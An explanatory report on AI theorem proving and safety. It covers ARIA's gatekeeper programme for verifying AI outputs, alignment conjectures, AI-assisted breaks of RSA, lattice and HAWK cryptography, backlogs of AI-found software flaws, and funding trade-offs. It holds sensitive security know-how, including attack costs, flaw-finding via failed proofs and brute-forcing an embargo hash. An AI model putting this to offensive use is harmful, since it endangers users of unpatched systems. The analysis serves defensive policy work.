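The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before anyone relies on them.

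In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the programme needed would probably soon arrive by default. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part to tools for modelling and verification.

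The programme also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme ends in 2027.

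ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so they don't show that Dickson was right about the physical world. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power systems and medical devices. But the programme's aim has shifted from guaranteeing the behaviour of powerful AI to protecting other systems, which is close to Omohundro's narrower aim.

The decision also supports the view that stronger provers aren't this work's greatest need, since ARIA expects AI companies to build them anyway. Ammann argues that, as AI produces more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people must be able to understand and check. Part of the money therefore goes to tools that help people write specifications, find the cases they forgot and agree on how much risk is acceptable, which a prover can't settle because it is partly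 a political question.

### Formal questions for alignment theory

In alignment theory, mathematicians try to prove general facts about AI systems or methods for supervising them. The hard part is often turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, if a neural network behaves well in every test for reasons researchers don't understand, they want to know whether a checkable explanation must exist.

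In 2025 Eric Neyman of the non-profit Alignment Research Center published a formal conjecture of this kind about circuits. Each circuit takes a string of 3n zeros and ones and scrambles it reversibly. A circuit is special if it never turns a string ending in n zeros into another string ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ strings that end this way, and in a random circuit each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing another, so the expected number that do is about 2ⁿ. With n = 10, that number is 1,024 and the probability that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit is very unlikely to be special by accident.

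The conjecture is that some fast program can confirm that any special circuit is special, given a suitable explanation of reasonable length. For at least 99% of random circuits, the program would accept no explanation. If something similar held for neural networks, a network that never does a certain dangerous thing would have an explanation short enough to check.

A prover can work on a question in this form without understanding why it matters for safety, which is one argument for safety researchers to prepare such questions in advance. As long as AI remains much better at proof than at choosing research directions, researchers with a list of precise questions could get some answered quickly and cheaply. At the 9% success rate of OpenAI's October test, a hundred questions from alignment theory that were no harder than OpenAI's problems would yield about nine answers.

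The number of answers isn't a good measure of the benefit, though. A theorem about random circuits helps with safety only if real networks resemble the circuits in the relevant way, which researchers would have to test by experiment. If they formalise a question too early, they could also spend effort on a version that is easy to state but irrelevant. As with the sorting program, a proof may settle exactly the question researchers posed and still be of no use to them.

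The period might also be short. If AI soon becomes good at choosing questions, it could write the list itself, and the preparation would gain researchers only a little time. That time could still be valuable if it came before companies handed most of their research to AI.

Alignment theory appears to have nothing yet comparable to the 123 verified libraries. Of the uses discussed here, it would benefit most directly from stronger provers, because a question that neither people nor current models have solved may only require greater mathematical ability. But the models that settled the autumn's famous problems are already far stronger than the tools most theorists had a year ago. For now, wider access to these models and a supply of well-chosen questions would probably achieve more than another improvement in proving.

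## How theorem-proving work could add to risk, and how to weigh it

Wider access to strong provers would help attackers and AI companies as well as safety researchers. Theorem-proving work could speed up AI research, weaken cryptography, or make software flaws easier to find. The risk from faster AI research depends on how much a prover's skill or training methods transfer to AI research, which is still unclear. The effects on cryptography and software are easier to judge because both fields had several public results in 2026. The results with the most practical importance today came from engineering rather than proofs.

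### Weaker cryptography

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption schemes, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, set in 2020, was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number on September 3. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which were found with Claude on September 19.

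Neither record involved a new algorithm. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu used a known method and open-source software, and that Cognition's coding agents helped adapt the software to graphics chips. The calculation used about $414,000 of computing, and its most expensive stage cost roughly a tenth of what the best previous public methods needed. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) likewise attributes the 896-bit record to coordinating computing capacity.

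The work this method needs to factor a number N is usually estimated as exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). By that estimate, breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, while breaking a 1,024-bit key takes only about 30 times as much. Current systems use keys of at least about 2,000 bits, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Some older systems still use 1,024 bits, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports Weis's view that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips could now break such keys. This is a real loss of security, but theorem proving did not contribute to it.

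Anthropic's results on lattices, by contrast, did come from mathematics. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding the grid point closest to a given position can be extremely hard. Much of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, relies on the difficulty of such problems. On November 30 Anthropic released four papers on lattices. Its research model Claude discovered the results, and the company published Lean versions of the main claims, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

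The main paper describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern allows shorter keys. For a lattice with k components, each of size n, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, gives the attack's running time as roughly n raised to the power poly(k) × log n, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows much more slowly than an exponential in n. When n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

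But the exponent also grows with k, and the more secure versions of the two affected American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use a larger k while keeping n at 256. At those sizes the attack is far slower than previously known methods, which are themselves impractical. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest version of either standard would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

The first reactions were more alarmed. Before the paper's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were not really post-quantum. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes Aaronson's later update that the effect may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the attack scales with the number of components. ML-KEM already protects connections in most web browsers and messages in Signal and iMessage. In *Answering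 your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organisations that use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to expose data through a mistake in a hurried change.

The same release also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which need longer keys. Anthropic found no better attack on them, and its other papers gave their security a firmer theoretical basis. One of the ten theorems OpenAI announced in July also concerns the closest-point problem and, according to thezvi, shows that even approximate solutions are hard to find. However, a proof that the worst cases are hard doesn't show that typical keys are hard to break. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that people should encourage attempts to break cryptography with the best AI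 models, because nothing else would make the schemes more trustworthy.

An earlier result shows how useful such attempts can be when they come before a scheme is in use. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduces the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. No real system used HAWK, so the attack was a serious setback for its designers but did not harm the public.

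Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it. Claude also found a faster attack on a version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, weakened to seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. That attack takes far too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that a method Claude had found in a week was correct. The lattice attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist. Formal proof is most valuable in cases like these, because it can confirm a weakness that nobody can demonstrate by running the attack.

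### More software flaws than people can fix

AI has found flaws in software much faster than people have repaired them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software, and Openwall (2026) recorded the same totals in May:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
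| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, and a patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November totals would be higher if the company had not removed duplicates and withdrawn findings.

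Some of the reports are wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but 63% of the findings sent to maintainers had skipped that review. The security firm VulnCheck doubts an earlier confirmation rate of 91.4%, partly because the public ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. It also cites the maintainer of the program curl, who found one flaw where five had been reported. Even if only half of the unreviewed reports are correct, the findings still include several thousand real flaws.

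Theorem proving contributed little to these discoveries. The reviewers confirm a flaw by reproducing it, not by checking a proof, and finding one mainly takes skill at reading and running code. But a prover could also help an attacker, because an attempt to prove a program safe tends to fail at the point where the program is unsafe. Claude found several flaws this way while verifying the 123 libraries, and an attacker with the same prover could look for similar flaws in any program whose code is public.

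Verification still favours defenders more than searching for flaws does. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and a careful search has a 90% chance of finding each one. The search will find all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and an attacker needs just one that it missed. A proof that the program has no memory errors rules out every flaw of that kind, as long as its assumptions hold.

This advantage helps only after people adopt the verified code. Clark, in *Import AI 442*, guessed early in 2026 that attackers would have the upper hand for some time because defences take a while to deploy. The table above supports that guess. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond.

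### The case for narrow provers

People who work on AI safety have argued about theorem proving for years. Optimists argue that a system that only proves theorems is less likely to cause a catastrophe than an AI that does science in general, because it can't run a laboratory or manage a company. The same limits make it less useful, but it could still verify programs and cryptographic code. Enough of that work might make information secure by default, even against attackers with powerful AI.

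One reply was that better proving doesn't determine what the specifications should be. The optimists accepted this, and the 123 libraries support it, since their specifications came from existing tests. Strong security might also protect the wrong people. For example, unbreakable privacy would make it harder for governments to use AI to watch for dangerous AI projects. The optimists expected the benefits to outweigh the harms.

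The optimists' case assumed that provers would continue to resemble AlphaGo, searching for good moves within a fixed set of rules. If provers came to resemble a system that could read and understand all of mathematics, the optimists would consider theorem proving no safer than other AI research.

That condition is now largely met, because the best provers are general models that also write software. Clark describes Numina-Lean-Agent, the open system built on a general coding agent, as part of a wider move away from specialised mathematical models. Two experts used it to formalise a research-level theorem in under two weeks of intermittent work. The formalisation runs to more than 8,000 lines of Lean, and the agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own. The argument from narrowness still applies to tools that can only write Lean, but few of the autumn's results came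 from such tools.

### Whether a careful developer could keep the methods private

AlphaProof's success in 2024 prompted a different argument, which doesn't depend on provers being weak. A safety-conscious project could build a proof assistant for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and decide. Much of the work in that field is looking for the right definitions, but researchers must also prove things about them, and better AI would speed up the proofs. The tool would become more helpful as AI became more dangerous. The project would keep its training methods secret, protect its code, and perhaps offer the prover only to selected researchers.

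Supporters of this plan did not think that theorems would speed up AI much, because AI progress doesn't mainly come from theorems. If that changed, they argued, developers would finally understand what they were building, which would be very good news. The autumn's theorems produced no faster training method, which is consistent with the first claim. The second is more doubtful, since a theorem could make training cheaper without explaining what a trained model will do.

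Critics were more worried about the research behind the prover. They argued that methods for teaching a model to prove theorems might also teach general models to reason, and that anyone who had built an outstanding prover would be valuable to every AI company. The work might also need so much computing power that only those companies could do it, and the ideas would then spread inside them. A supporter replied that mathematics is special because it offers an almost unlimited supply of problems with checkable answers. A critic suggested that models could instead learn to judge individual steps of reasoning, which would make the methods useful outside mathematics.

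Developers have since done roughly what the critic described, for example with DeepSeek's verifiers for informal proofs and OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model. These examples show that mathematical training can extend to problems without a formal checker, but not that methods from provers made AI research faster.

The worry about computing is less serious now that a small group can build a prover by giving an existing general model access to Lean. Such a group has few training methods to hide, but it depends on a model whose developer decides who else can use it and for what. Secrecy matters more for a large company that discovers a new way to train a model to reason, and the plan's supporters never claimed that such a company's work would be beneficial.

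### Whether anyone can set a limit on the consequences

The founding of the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics prompted *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, which supports the hope that formal methods will make both mathematics and the motivations of AI systems easier to understand. The paper also raises a worry that applies even if a prover's developer keeps all its work secret. Nobody knows how to limit which problems superhuman mathematical reasoning could solve, and these might include how to build an AI that pursues its own goals in the real world.

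Part of the argument concerns memory. Language models of the GPT-3 era mostly reacted to the text in front of them and could not sustain a line of thought. Mathematical results record thoughts precisely, and each new one builds on earlier ones. A model that learned to predict what follows from a set of assumptions would therefore be learning to think like a mathematician, and a developer could run many copies of it at high speed.

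Events in 2026 gave this worry some support. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous assumption about how long it takes to solve a type of logic puzzle. CIRG notes that researchers have already used the refutation to design slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, and these attacks need only ordinary computers. Anthropic's separate quantum attack also surprised experts. If specialists can't predict which encryption schemes a new theorem will affect, they are unlikely to predict all its effects on AI.

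Still, the lack of a known limit doesn't make a large effect likely. The same worry applies to any AI that becomes better at reasoning, so it gives no special reason to avoid theorem proving now that general models do it well. Hardly any technical research could meet the article's standard of being "definitely beneficial". A funder needs a rougher comparison, one that gives some weight to a small chance of a very large effect without letting it decide the question.

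### Differential technology development

One approach is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technology development, which is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A funder who follows it considers whether protection will arrive before the danger it is meant to prevent, and doesn't have to decide whether AI progress as a whole is good or bad.

Suppose attackers will be able to exploit a certain kind of flaw in 12 months, and defenders will finish verifying the important programs in 18. The programs will be exposed for six months. If a better prover brings both dates forward by four months, the exposure still lasts six months but starts in month 8. If instead a team writes the specifications early, so that defenders finish in 11 months while attackers still need 12, the exposure disappears.

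By this principle, verifying a widely used library is clearly protective. Building a stronger prover is protective only if defenders gain more from it than attackers and AI developers do. They might, because a defender can prove a property once for everyone who uses the program, but building a prover doesn't ensure that anyone uses it this way. Cryptanalysis is protective when it is done before a scheme such as HAWK enters public use, and harmful when the scheme is already in use and hard to replace.

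### The safetywashing test

"Safetywashing" means presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety proposed a test for it in 2024. They score many models on general capability and check how closely a supposed safety measure correlates with those scores. If the correlation is 0.9, general capability accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety measure. Developers will then raise the measure anyway by building more capable models, so special funding for it probably adds little.

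A benchmark for proving theorems in Lean would probably fail this test as a measure of safety, because scores on hard mathematics rise with general capability. A funder who paid for a prover and pointed to its higher score would be taking credit for progress AI companies were about to make anyway. ARIA reasoned similarly when it cancelled the specialised AI in its Safeguarded AI programme.

The number of important programs with a verified specification is a better measure. It isn't a property of a model, so it has no correlation with capability in the test's sense. But it might have risen without the extra work. Companies have reasons to verify software that protects their own money, while a small open-source library that thousands of programs depend on may have no one to pay for verification.

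Something can fail the test and still be harmless and useful. A more capable model may write code with fewer flaws, which is good for safety even though that improvement needs no help from a safety funder. A measure made of random noise would pass the test, because it has no correlation with capability, so passing isn't enough to show that something is useful.

### A break-even calculation

The considerations so far can be put into a simple formula:

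Net value = B − t × m × H

B is the safety benefit of a project, and t is the share of its progress that transfers to AI research. If all of the project's progress transferred, it would bring AI research forward by m months. H is the harm from each month AI research is brought forward, measured in the same units as B. Everything here is invented to show how the formula works.

If B is 2, m is 1 and H is 4, the net value is 2 − 4t. The project breaks even at t = 0.5. With t = 0.3 its net value is 0.8, and with t = 0.7 it is −0.8. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is good overall would make H negative, and the project would then be worthwhile at any t.

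No experiment has measured t. Huan and colleagues measured gains outside mathematics, but these are test results for a small model and provide little evidence about the pace of AI research. Harm through cryptography or software flaws would also have to be subtracted. If that harm is 0.5, the break-even point falls from 0.5 to (2 − 0.5)/4 = 0.375.

An average value of t can also mislead. Suppose there is an 80% chance that t is 0.1 and m is 1, and a 20% chance that everything transfers and brings AI research forward by five months. The average t is only 0.28, which looks safe, but the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 × 5 × 4 = 4.32, so the net value is −2.32. The worry about unlimited consequences is best understood as a claim that the unlikely cases are bad enough to dominate the average.

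Now suppose that general models can already prove theorems. A new prover will bring AI research forward by much less, because the companies doing that research have something similar. Part of B disappears for the same reason. Say that 1.5 of the original benefit came from the prover and 0.5 from using it to specify and verify software. General models would have supplied 90% of what the prover offers, both to safety and to AI research, but they don't decide what to verify or persuade anyone to adopt the result:

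| Project (invented figures) | B | m | Break-even t | Net value at t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and use a prover, before general models could do the same | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Build a prover now | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.03 |
| Specify and verify software with existing models | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.44 |

Building a prover now would do almost no harm and almost no good. Using existing models is worth nearly 15 times as much. The m for using existing models isn't zero, because AI companies can use verification to make their own software faster, but t can't exceed 1, so on these figures that project can't do net harm.

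The result depends on the 90%. If a company found a much better way to train provers, one not already used to train general models, it would be back in the first row, with a larger m. The figures therefore support relaxed rules for people who connect existing models to Lean, and more caution about new training methods.

### Choices for funders and developers

Each of the main options changes a different part of the calculation:

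| Option | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build stronger provers | Raises B, but also m | AI companies will probably do it anyway |
| Apply existing provers | Raises B | Helps only if people adopt the verified code |
| Write specifications | Raises B, whoever builds the prover | Needs experts, and errors can go unnoticed |
| Limit access to the strongest models | Lowers the harm from attacks for a time | Keeps out defenders and alignment researchers too |
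| Withhold training methods | Lowers t | Other developers may find the same methods |

For most funders, applying provers and writing specifications look like the best options, ideally while also paying the people who maintain the software. Anthropic had found about 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside firms had reviewed 17% of them. Getting better at finding flaws would mostly add to this backlog. Proofs that remove a whole class of flaws would reduce it, as would paying maintainers to fix known flaws.

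In cryptography, funders can also limit the harm if they misjudge the risk. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker must break both, and designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace one scheme with another. It also recommends that standards bodies approve more kinds of scheme, even less efficient ones. These measures would help against any surprising theorem, whether a person or an AI proved it.

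Limiting access to a model can give defenders time to fix flaws before others can exploit them. In mid-2026 Anthropic was still keeping models of the Mythos class out of general release, according to eWeek, while its partners used them to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times the usual number of patches. That time will run out, because other developers will build equally capable models. Limiting access also prevents some theorists from using the best model to answer their questions.

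A developer can delay publishing results without limiting the model. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in late July. It gave cryptographers the lattice papers on November 16, two weeks before the public saw them. The company has acknowledged that a discovery with immediate consequences for real systems would be harder to handle. It says governments, academics and industry should help decide in advance what to do about one.

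Even two weeks of secrecy proved difficult. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it lets someone prove later that they knew the text without revealing it now. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched. Anthropic also uses hashes in its ledger of software flaws, where they work better because a detailed report is much harder to guess than a title.

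Withholding training methods is more promising than withholding results, because outsiders can benefit from a theorem or a patch without knowing how the developer trained the model. Withholding methods makes most sense when they seem likely to improve reasoning in general. Developers should be more open about failures. CIRG asks AI companies to share which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt, since a scheme that survives a serious attack by a strong model deserves more trust than one nobody has tried to break.
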